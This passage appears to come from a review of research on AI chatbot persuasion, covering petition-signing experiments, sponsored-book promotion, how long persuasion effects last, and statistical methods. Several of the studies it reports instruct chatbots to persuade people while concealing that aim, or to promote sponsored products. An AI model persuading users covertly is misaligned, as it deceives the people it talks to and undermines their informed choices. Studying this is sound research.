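Part of the problem was that researchers had asked about general attitudes but observed specific actions. Someone's general attitude to the church is a poor guide to whether they will give it money, since they may prefer to help in another way, such as organizing a picnic. According to Ajzen and colleagues, eight studies directly compared general attitudes with attitudes towards a specific action. General attitudes correlated with the action at 0.13, and attitudes towards the action itself at 0.54. A researcher who wants to predict signatures on a petition should therefore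 ask people how they feel about signing it, as well as what they think of the cause.

These correlations compare people with one another, so they don't show how much behaviour changes when a message changes someone's mind. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions relative to a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

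When people's intentions and actions differ, it is mostly because they intended to act and didn't. People who don't intend to exercise, use condoms or attend a cancer screening rarely do so, but between 26% and 57% of people who intend to do these things don't follow through. A chatbot that produces many good intentions may therefore produce far fewer actions.

### Ranking endpoints by cost

The psychologist Donald Campbell suggested in 1963 that LaPiere's hotels were less inconsistent than they looked. Turning away a couple at the desk is harder than refusing them by letter, so a moderately prejudiced owner might refuse them only by letter. Researchers could apply the same reasoning to a persuasion study by ranking its endpoints according to how difficult each is for the participant.

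| Endpoint | Cost to the participant | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stated attitude | Almost nothing | Whether the person would act on it |
| Stated intention | Almost nothing yet | Whether the person follows through |
| Click | A moment's effort | Whether it shows support or curiosity |
| Signature | A name, an email address and future emails | Whether the person would give time or money |
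| Donation | Money, though often money the researchers have just provided | Whether the person would give their own |
| Verified vote | A trip or a postal form, by a fixed date | Whom the person voted for |

The order is rough, because giving away 10p of a bonus may bother someone less than handing over an email address, and a habitual voter would have voted anyway.

Some evidence suggests that attitudes predict behaviour less well when the behaviour is more difficult and social pressure is stronger. The meta-analysis *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* estimated a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour when difficulty and social pressure were average, and 0.30 when both were one standard deviation above average.

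Campbell's explanation doesn't cover every case. Ajzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could agree to contribute to a scholarship fund, first hypothetically and then with real money. Some agreed only when the question was hypothetical. Their attitudes towards contributing were no less favourable than those of the people who paid, so a more careful attitude question would not have identified them.

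### Asking people to sign a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. They collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each study used eight real petitions, and six appeared in both. The causes included proportional representation, better conditions for mother pigs, limits on facial recognition and the right to work for asylum seekers.

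The researchers randomly assigned each person to a petition and to either a persuasive or a neutral conversation, with about one in five having the neutral conversation as a control. They instructed the persuasive models to get the person to sign without revealing that aim. The neutral models discussed subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organization behind it before and after the conversation, which lasted about seven minutes.

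All participants then had the chance to sign. Those who said they wanted to could open a petition form, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization, and press a button to sign. They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. This is a much stricter measure than asking people whether they would sign.

The form sent people's details to the petition website, and the researchers did not store them. This protected privacy, but it meant they could not check whether an address was genuine or whether the signer later unsubscribed.

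The table shows the effects of a persuasive conversation compared with a neutral one.

| Outcome | Study 1 (8,000 responses) | Study 2 (9,950 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organization | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Average donation from a bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +8p | Not measured |
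| Clicks in a dull task, out of 100 | +2.3 | Not measured |

In the second row, people chose between the petition's organization and an independent charity evaluator, and in Study 2 they could also choose neither. The effect on donations was 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus.

The dull task was the experiment's closest test of effort. Each click raised 3p for the organization, so the extra 2.3 clicks were worth about 7p. This small effect depended partly on the child poverty petition and was no longer statistically significant without it.

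The chatbot's effect on signing was larger in the second study, which had newer models, two different petitions and a new set of persuasive strategies. The new strategies can't fully explain the increase, because one instruction, to provide facts about the issue, appeared in both studies and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.

In Study 2, the effect on signing the petition was larger than the effect on support for it, the opposite of what old research on attitudes and behaviour would suggest. Support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, which is at least 0.39 standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. Some actions may be easier to change than opinions, because plenty of people already agree with a cause but have never got round to acting on it.

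### Were the two effects unrelated?

The petition study's most consequential claim is that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. If that is right, the instruction or model that shifts attitudes most may not be the one that gets the most people to act, and much of the existing research has ranked them by the wrong outcome.

The correlation is between kinds of conversation, not individuals. Study 1 had 15 kinds, one for each combination of five models and three types of persuasive instruction. For each kind, the researchers calculated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. It would have been close to 1 if the kinds of conversation that changed attitudes most had also won the most signatures. Across the eight strategies in Study 2, the correlation was 0.18.

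Both figures are imprecise because so few conversations were compared. The 95% interval is roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The abstract's phrase "no evidence of a correlation" is accurate, but "uncorrelated", which appears in a heading of the same paper, is too strong for these data.

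Noise in the estimates also pulls such a correlation towards zero. If reliability is the share of the variation between conditions that is real, then roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of attitude effects × reliability of signing effects)

In Study 2, the test of whether the eight strategies differed gives an estimate of how reliable the signing effects are. The test statistic was 22.42, and noise alone would give about 7, so about 1 − 7 ÷ 22.42 = 69% of the variation was real. A true correlation of 1 between attitude effects and signing effects would therefore appear as about √0.69 = 0.83, even if the attitude effects were measured perfectly.

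Correcting for this raises the observed 0.18 only to about 0.22. In Study 2, having just eight strategies is a bigger problem than noise. Study 1 had only about 430 people in each persuasive condition, compared with about 1,000 in Study 2, so noise probably affected its results more.

Participants also could not choose their petition, and many may have had little personal interest in it, which could weaken the link between attitudes and actions. In an older study of students facing a proposed new exam, attitudes predicted signing a petition and offering other help much better among the students the exam would affect most. Correlations for single actions were 0.60 to 0.74 in that group, compared with 0.24 to 0.42 among those least affected.

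### Facts changed minds without winning extra signatures

The randomly assigned instructions provide better evidence. In Study 1, telling the model to provide information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions. The two approaches had almost the same effect on signing, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In Study 2, the information strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other seven strategies.

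The standard error of that 4-point gap is at most about 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also preregistered the comparison for Study 2 after finding the pattern in Study 1.

This fits what participants said about learning. Across the 15 conditions in Study 1, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support and at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The intervals, roughly 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.6 to 0.4, don't overlap. Study 2 gave similar figures. But neither study randomly assigned how much people learned, and people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

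Facts can still get people to act. The information strategy produced 16 more signatures per hundred people than a neutral chat did. It outperformed the other strategies at changing attitudes, as it had in the Levers experiments, but not at getting signatures.

The seven other strategies in Study 2 had more similar effects on signing than one might expect. One stirred up emotions, one appealed to the person's identity, one asked people to imagine regretting not having signed, and one explained what a single signature could achieve. Getting people to make increasingly specific commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, and helping them plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2. A combined strategy, which let the model choose freely among all the techniques, raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

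The success of planning is slightly surprising because plans usually help people who would otherwise forget what they meant to do, and here the chance to sign came moments after the chat. Perhaps making a plan works as a kind of promise. Ajzen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an explicit commitment to return a survey worked as well as a plan for returning it, and adding the plan to the commitment did not help further.

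### Persuasion and mobilization

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. For example, a leaflet explaining why a congestion charge would cut pollution is meant to persuade, while a message telling supporters that the consultation closes on Friday is meant to mobilize.

In the petition study, the conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not firmly supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. Firm supporters had less room to rise on the attitude scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

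When two conversations both persuade non-supporters and mobilize supporters, the one that changes attitudes more can produce less action. Suppose half of 100 people already support a petition. A conversation full of facts raises the other half's support by 12 scale points and gets 5 extra supporters to sign. A conversation that urges action raises the other half's support by only 4 points but gets 10 extra supporters to sign. If supporters' own ratings don't change, the factual conversation has a larger effect on average attitudes (6 points compared with 2) but a smaller effect on the signing rate (5 percentage points compared with 10).

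In the example, a non-supporter who moves from 20 to 32 still opposes the petition and has no reason to sign it. A supporter at 85 may sign if simply asked. An attitude study would detect the first person's shift but not the effect of the request on the second.

The difference matters for elections as well. Persuading someone who was going to vote for the other side changes the margin by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. Getting a supporter to turn out changes it by one, but may be much easier. An estimate based only on changes of opinion would leave out the votes gained through turnout.

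### Does a signature in a paid survey count as real behaviour?

The signatures were real for a campaign group's purposes, because each one gave the group a name, an email address and permission to write again. The control group had the same chance to sign, so the 12.8 and 19.7 points measure what a persuasive chat added to the effect of being asked.

But the setting made signing unusually easy. Participants earned about £12 an hour, which kept them in a conversation that many would have ignored elsewhere. The form appeared right after the conversation, before they could forget it or hear a counterargument. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that these actions required fairly little of participants and that such engagement may be hard to scale outside a paid survey.

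Demand effects may also account for some of the signatures. Someone who has spent seven minutes hearing about a petition, and then sees a form for signing it, can probably guess what the researchers hope for. Having to give a name and an email address makes people less likely to sign just to oblige the researchers, but doesn't rule it out. The control group also learned nothing more about the petition from the neutral chat, so a short page describing the campaign might have produced some of the extra signatures by itself.

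Donations from a bonus have a similar limitation. In both this experiment and the canvasser experiment, people gave away money that the researchers had just given them. It would be more convincing if people donated their own money a week later, attended a meeting or wrote to an MP. The evidence so far suggests that a chatbot can get people to take a small political action immediately after a conversation.

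### What purchases and votes would add

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured persuasion by the books people chose. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent ebook readers picked a book to receive from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot merely listed them first and 22.4% when people used an ordinary search page.

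Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1 instead. Most people in every group preferred the dollar. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues read this as a sign that people persuaded by the chatbot valued their choices as much as anyone else did.

If 35% of people kept their book, whether or not it was sponsored, then 21.4% of those who talked to the persuasive chatbot would have ended up with a sponsored book that they preferred to a dollar, compared with 7.8% of those who used the search page. The gap would be 13.6 percentage points instead of 38.8. That is still large, and it better reflects what the seller would gain.

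Retailers' records could show whether people spend their own money, return the product or buy it again. Chat transcripts are a poor substitute, because a person can thank the assistant for its advice and then buy something else or nothing. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026), which examines what such transcripts can establish, notes that persuasion experiments don't show how often advice in ordinary conversations leads to a sale.

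Official turnout records have two advantages over asking people whether they voted. Kraus found that attitudes seemed to predict behaviour better when participants reported their own behaviour, perhaps partly because they wanted to appear consistent. Turnout records avoid this problem, and they also cover people who would never answer a follow-up survey.

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a voter turnout experiment with 61 million social media users, which Bond and colleagues published in 2012. Messages that showed people their peers' voting behaviour raised turnout, while informational messages had no detectable effect. This only loosely resembles the petition result, since a short message on a social network is very different from a chatbot setting out the evidence on an issue.

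Turnout records can't show whether a chatbot changed anyone's choice of candidate, because the ballot is secret. Precinct results show how people voted, but only as totals. To use them, researchers would have to randomly choose which precincts to offer the chatbot to, and enough residents would have to accept for the effect to be detectable in the totals.

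## How long the effects last

The petition signers acted within minutes of the chat, so the campaign groups kept their signatures whether or not people still agreed a month later. A campaign that talks to voters in September gains nothing unless some of the effect lasts until they vote. Most experiments did not test this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, reports that nearly all of them measured persuasion immediately after the exposure and few surveyed participants again later.

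An effect measured seconds after a conversation can fade. At that point, the arguments are still fresh and nobody has argued the other side. Within days, people may forget most of what they read, talk to a friend who disagrees, or drift back to a view that fits their other opinions. Some may have gone along with the chatbot without really agreeing.

### Asking the same people again

In a follow-up survey, researchers ask the same people the same question later. They need to survey the control group again too.

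Suppose average support for a congestion charge starts at 55 in both groups, then reaches 66 after a persuasive chat and 56 after a neutral one. The immediate effect is 10 scale points. Over the next month the council advertises the benefits of the charge, and support in the control group rises to 62 while the treatment group stays at 66. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 4, but a researcher who followed only the treatment group would report that it had lasted in full.

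Some people never answer the second survey, which can make the groups less comparable, just as quitting a chat can. Researchers should check whether the groups lost people at different rates and whether those who left had different attitudes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 47 of 53 participants returned after about two weeks, and the researchers found no significant link between dropping out and gender. With only six dropouts, the test had little chance of detecting one, and checking gender reveals little about whether the people who left had changed their moral views.

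### Calculating retention

Retention is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later survey:

retention = later effect ÷ immediate effect

If the immediate effect is 10 points with a standard error of 1, and the later effect is 4 points with a standard error of 1.2, retention is 40%. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

0.4 × √[(1 ÷ 10)² + (1.2 ÷ 4)²] = 0.13

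and the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 65%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the later effect, whose error is large relative to its size. In practice the errors are usually correlated, because the same people give both ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 61%.

High retention estimates can be just as uncertain. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI raised people's scores for intellectual humility, and the effect was almost the same 14 days later, with a reported retention of 102%. But the interval around the change between the two surveys extended about half the size of the effect in each direction, so the true retention could plausibly be from about 50% to 150%. "No detectable decay" is a fair description, but the result doesn't rule out substantial decay.

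### What earlier research found

In studies from before chatbots, the effects of persuasion faded at different rates. Gerber and colleagues (2011) found that televised campaign advertising strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded rapidly. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found longer-lasting effects from newspaper opinion pieces. Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that the effects of canvassers' doorstep conversations about transgender rights held for three months.

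The three studies covered different subjects, so they don't establish that effects last longer when people have to read or talk instead of just watching. Voters in an election, for example, hear far more competing messages than people usually do about transgender rights. The campaign experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled also suggested that effects fade during an election, though the estimates were imprecise.

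### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the first prominent evidence that AI persuasion can last. Its design was much the same as that of *Just the Facts*. Participants had a three-round debunking conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which lasted about eight minutes.

In the first of two experiments by Costello and colleagues, belief fell by 16.8 scale points more in the treatment group than in the control group. They contacted participants again after 10 days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, belief changed by 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, or about three-quarters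 of the immediate effect.

The fall in belief lasted, but only 27.4% of the treatment group ended the conversation below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton says that most people still believed the theory, and argues that they still have the needs that attracted them to it. If those needs were strong enough to restore the belief, we would expect some rebound within two months, but the experiment found none. The same needs could still lead people to adopt a different conspiracy theory.

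A later experiment gives some evidence against that. Two months after the study on the Trump assassination attempt, Costello and colleagues found that people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a new event.

*Science*, which published the 2024 paper, has issued an expression of concern about it, a notice that warns readers of unresolved problems. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that their corrected results matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

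Costello, Pennycook and Rand's public data archive has included corrected files since September 2026. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The original percentages imply about 762 people in the first experiment, so the correction reduced that sample by a net of about 14. The archive still describes a reduction of about 20% in belief in conspiracy theories that lasted two months.

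The immediate effect also has outside support. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The article doesn't mention whether they surveyed people again months later. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the immediate finding to another kind of conspiracy theory, but their team overlaps with the original one. The finding that the effect does not decay is the one most in need of independent replication.

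### Political attitudes after one month and ten

Changes in political attitudes have lasted less well. In the first Levers experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. For one set of chats, 36% of the immediate effect remained, and for another, 42%. An immediate effect of about 9 points would therefore shrink to between 3 and 4 points.

Lin and colleagues also contacted participants again after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the remaining effect at roughly one-third. In the American presidential experiment, people who had talked to AIs supporting opposing candidates initially differed by 2.9 points, so about 1 point would remain. The first chats took place in August and September 2024, so this small difference would have persisted while participants were hearing from both sides of the campaign.

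The longest follow-up is in the latest version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the people who had discussed British policies with an AI, a layperson, a debater or a canvasser 5 to 10 months earlier. About 69% of them (2,782 of 4,055) rated their attitudes again. The researchers calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations, so a change in who answered could not distort the ratio of the later effect to the immediate one.

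| Experiment | Time since conversation | Immediate effect, scale points | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable decay |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, British policies | 1 month | About 9 | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential candidates | 1 month | 2.9 (gap between opposing AIs) | About a third |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 14% |
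| The same, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 5% |

In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' to 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9). AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger, but the retention figures don't show that it is more durable. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the immediate effects, the intervals imply that AI retained 3% to 26% of its immediate effect and humans −15% to 26%. The researchers claim only that AI retained at least as large a share.

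About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. But the charity kept the money from the first, so a short-lived effect can still be valuable to anyone who asks for the donation straight away.

The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. People assigned to AI and to human persuaders returned at similar rates, and AI's larger effect on attitudes remained after the researchers adjusted for possible differences between those who returned and those who did not.

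Together, the British results suggest that decay slows over time. If a conversation lost 60% of its remaining effect every month, 40% would remain after one month but only 0.01% after ten (0.4¹⁰), far less than the observed 14%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it fits a pattern in which much of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts.

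### What makes a change last

A common explanation for lasting effects is that people thought hard about the arguments. In the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, attitude change lasts when people evaluate arguments carefully and fades when they rely on superficial cues, such as an attractive speaker. Conversation might encourage careful thought because people have to put their own views into words and answer objections.

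In a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*, Sheen (2025) followed people for 18 weeks to test whether such conversations have lasting effects. Americans talked to GPT-3.5 for about four minutes about legalizing the sale of kidneys. The control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own position, so they also had to think about the issue. The number of participants fell from 632 to 499 after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after 18.

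After 18 weeks, support on a 9-point scale was 0.32 points above its starting level in the chatbot groups and 0.04 points below it in the control group. The rise in the chatbot groups was statistically significant, and Sheen concludes that the change persisted. But the 0.36-point difference between the chatbot and control groups was not significant (p = 0.15), with an interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The immediate rise in the chatbot groups was about 0.6 points, so the data are compatible with the effect having disappeared completely or not having faded.

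The thesis also reports that only arguments told as stories still worked after seven weeks. The p-values were 0.045 for stories and 0.08 for arguments about overall benefit, just either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. A direct test found no sign that the change in attitudes over those seven weeks differed by type of argument (p = 0.77).

If persuasion lasts because people think carefully about what they are told, AI's effects should perhaps fade faster than those of human persuaders, because a model's long, rapid messages leave less time to evaluate each claim. The 10-month follow-up did not show AI's effects fading faster, but the estimate of how much of the human persuaders' effect lasted was too uncertain for this result to count strongly against the theory.

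New information may also explain why conspiracy beliefs stayed lower while policy attitudes drifted back. Someone who learns that a supposed piece of evidence is false may have no reason to return to the theory, whereas an argument for a policy can lose its influence when the person hears one against it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues found that debunking worked much less well without evidence and reasoning, though that result concerns the immediate effect. No experiment has directly compared conspiracy beliefs with policy attitudes.

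In a second experiment, Sheen found that people who said they remembered the chat vividly a week later had changed their attitudes more, but how accurately they remembered the arguments made no difference. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reasons for it, or those who changed their minds may have found the conversation more memorable.

Participants may also remember their previous answer and repeat it to appear consistent, although this becomes less likely over ten months, particularly for people who rated several issues. Researchers could test for this by skipping the immediate rating for a random subset of each group and asking those people only at the follow-up.

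*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* argues that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by participants trying to please researchers. That argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained. The 11 points that disappeared could have been real persuasion that faded, or could partly reflect answers that people never firmly held, and researchers can't tell which from the follow-up.

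### Repeated conversations and opposing arguments

Every retention figure in the table measures an effect after the persuasion has stopped, but people who use a chatbot every day might discuss the same subject with it many times. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the effect just after a conversation would level off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which may be wrong, since Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each question in the quiz experiment. Only an experiment that repeats the conversations, for example over several weeks, can show whether the effects add up.

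A follow-up also can't show which opposing arguments people heard in the meantime, or how they would have responded to a strong one. Researchers can test people's responses by presenting an opposing argument themselves. Broockman and Kalla did this in their study of transgender rights and found that support for an anti-discrimination law remained higher even after voters had seen counter-arguments.

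A similar experiment tested warnings written by AI. Researchers recruited 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election, according to WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis. Some read a warning about a false election rumour, while others read about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting the rumour, adapted from real articles on the right-wing site Breitbart.

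Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who had not read the warning, and fell slightly among those who had. The warning reduced confidence by 0.55 points overall, and a smaller effect remained a week later. The warning therefore still worked when people saw one opposing article almost immediately afterwards. An opposing argument a month later, when people have partly forgotten the warning, would be a harder test.

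## Sample size, preregistration and replication

Five to ten months after people discussed British policies with an AI, the remaining effect on their answers was 1.9 scale points. An effect that small is hard to measure because people's answers differ by far more than that. In a small experiment, chance differences between the groups can hide the effect or make it look several times larger.

### How many people an experiment needs

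Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. "Detects" usually means that the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen only 5% of the time if there were no effect. Researchers often aim for 80% power. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) explains that this requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero.

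If each of two groups has *n* people and answers have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the groups is *s*√(2 ÷ *n*). Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *s* ÷ *d*)²

In the congestion-charge example, the standard deviation is 28 points. Detecting an effect of 2 points would take 2 × (2.8 × 28 ÷ 2)² = 3,073 people per group, or more than 6,000 in total. Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

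Asking people for their views before the chat considerably reduces the required sample, because researchers can adjust for differences that already existed. If ratings before and after the chat have a correlation of *r*, the required sample shrinks to 1 − *r*² of its original size. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% of 3,073, or about 1,100 people per group.

The earlier question may also reduce the effect itself, by about 20% in Jordan and colleagues' experiments. The 2-point effect would then be 1.6 points, and detecting it would take about 1,730 people per group, still far fewer than 3,073.

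### Comparing one AI with another

Two persuasive chatbots move people in the same direction, so the difference between them is usually much smaller than the effect of either one. The table shows how many people are needed to detect each of three differences from the Levers experiments with 80% power, assuming a standard deviation of 28 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Comparison | Difference, scale points | People per group |
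|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to persuade, against control | 8.3 | 64 |
| Instruction to use facts, against plain instruction | 2.3 | 845 |
| Personal information, against none | 0.4 | About 24,000 |

A study with 100 people per group could show that a chatbot persuades people but would probably fail to show which instruction works best. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tens of thousands of conversations, so their estimate of personalization's effect was fairly precise, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

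Even a very large study can have few people per model. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 24 language models in an experiment with 25,982 Americans, which leaves at most about 1,080 people per model on average. With a standard deviation of 28 points and no rating taken before the message, the smallest gap between two models that a sample this size can reliably detect is about 3.4 points. The preregistered analysis estimated how persuasiveness changed with model size across all the models, which makes much better use of the data than ranking them.

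Testing whether an instruction helps one model more than another takes still more participants. The test compares two differences, so it needs four groups instead of two, and each group must be twice as large to give the same precision. Adding participants doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing too few issues.

### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can easily miss a real effect, and when it does find one, the estimate is usually too large. With 200 people per group and no baseline rating, the standard error is 2.8 points, so only estimates larger than about 5.5 points in either direction are significant. If the true effect is 2 points, a significant estimate must be at least about 2.7 times the true effect or point in the wrong direction.

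The next table shows how this changes with sample size when the true effect is 2 points. The last column gives the average size of the significant estimates, regardless of their direction.

| People per group | Earlier rating (correlation 0.8) | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average significant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 5.5 | 11% | 6.8 |
| 200 | Yes | 3.3 | 22% | 4.3 |
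| 800 | No | 2.7 | 30% | 3.6 |
| 1,106 | Yes | 1.4 | 80% | 2.3 |
| 3,073 | No | 1.4 | 80% | 2.3 |

Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average significant estimate divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, in which case the study would report that the chatbot pushed people away from its position. In the first row, the exaggeration ratio is 3.4 and about 3% of significant estimates have the wrong sign.

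Exaggerated estimates can also lead later researchers to recruit too few people. If a team plans its study to detect the 6.8 points that a small study reported, the formula gives 266 people per group. If the true effect is 2 points, the new study has only about a 13% chance of a significant result, so it will probably "fail to replicate" a real effect.

Researchers need an estimate of the true effect from outside a study to judge how much the study might exaggerate it. Gelman and Carlin illustrate this with a study of 2,972 people which reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter. Earlier research on births had mostly found differences of about 1 percentage point or less. Even if the true difference were 1 percentage point, statistically significant estimates from a study of that size would be eight times too large on average, and about one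 in five would have the wrong sign.

If the true benefit of personalization is about 0.4 points, as in the Levers experiments, a study with 200 people per group and an earlier rating would have to overestimate the benefit about eightfold to find it statistically significant. A large benefit in a small study is therefore weak evidence against the Levers result, although personalization could work better in another setting.

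Gelman himself doesn't typically use these calculations because he doesn't want to summarize results by statistical significance, as he explains in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (Gelman, 2016). Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, because the 2014 article recommends doing them both before and after collecting data. The calculations are still a useful warning about significant results from small studies. But the exaggeration comes from focusing only on significant estimates, so researchers can avoid much of it by publishing every estimate with its interval.

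### What preregistration prevents

Researchers who can choose among many analyses are more likely to find a statistically significant result by chance. Suppose a team measures five outcomes, analyses either everyone or only people who initially disagreed, and either keeps or excludes people who failed an attention check. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible results. If the chatbot had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would be lower because the analyses share data, but still well above 5%.

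In a preregistration, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then check whether the researchers chose the outcome, subgroup or exclusions after seeing which ones gave the best result. For a chatbot experiment, a useful plan names the exact question participants will answer and when, the models and instructions, and the main comparison. It also states how the analysis will treat people who quit and when to stop recruiting.

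Researchers can still explore their data, as long as they identify which analyses they had not planned. In a preregistered analysis of model size across all their models, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. They had not preregistered the separate estimates for models they had tuned the same way and models tuned by their developers. The interval for the difference between those estimates runs from 0.1 to 2.8 points, so the difference is less certain than the overall trend.

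### What preregistration can't fix

A preregistered study can still use a poor measure. Planning the analysis in advance does nothing to prevent ceiling effects, for example.

Preregistration also works only if somebody compares the plan with the paper. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper on how rigorous methods make findings easier to replicate, Protzko and colleagues claimed to have preregistered all their confirmatory tests and analyses. Bak-Coleman and Devezer found that the plan did not include the analysis behind the paper's title. The journal retracted the paper after investigating for more than seven months. According to the retraction notice, quoted by Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the researchers selected outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The paper's reviewers seem not to have checked the analysis against the plan,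 according to Collins in *The preregistration halo*.

A vague preregistered plan is little better than none, because almost any analysis will fit it. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a blog post, criticizes a published paper whose plan was too vague to be useful and whose researchers apparently didn't follow it. The post credits preregistration with exposing the problem, but only after the paper was published.

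### Correcting for many comparisons

Even a researcher who plans every test in advance will get some false positives if there are enough tests. For instance, the eight instructions in the Levers experiments form 28 pairs. If all eight worked equally well, we would expect one or two pairs to differ significantly by chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 28 tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0018. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect a given difference with 80% power.

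The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni and is meant to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results below 5%. Researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests. They then treat the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and all the smaller ones, as significant. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.3, four results are significant under this method, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

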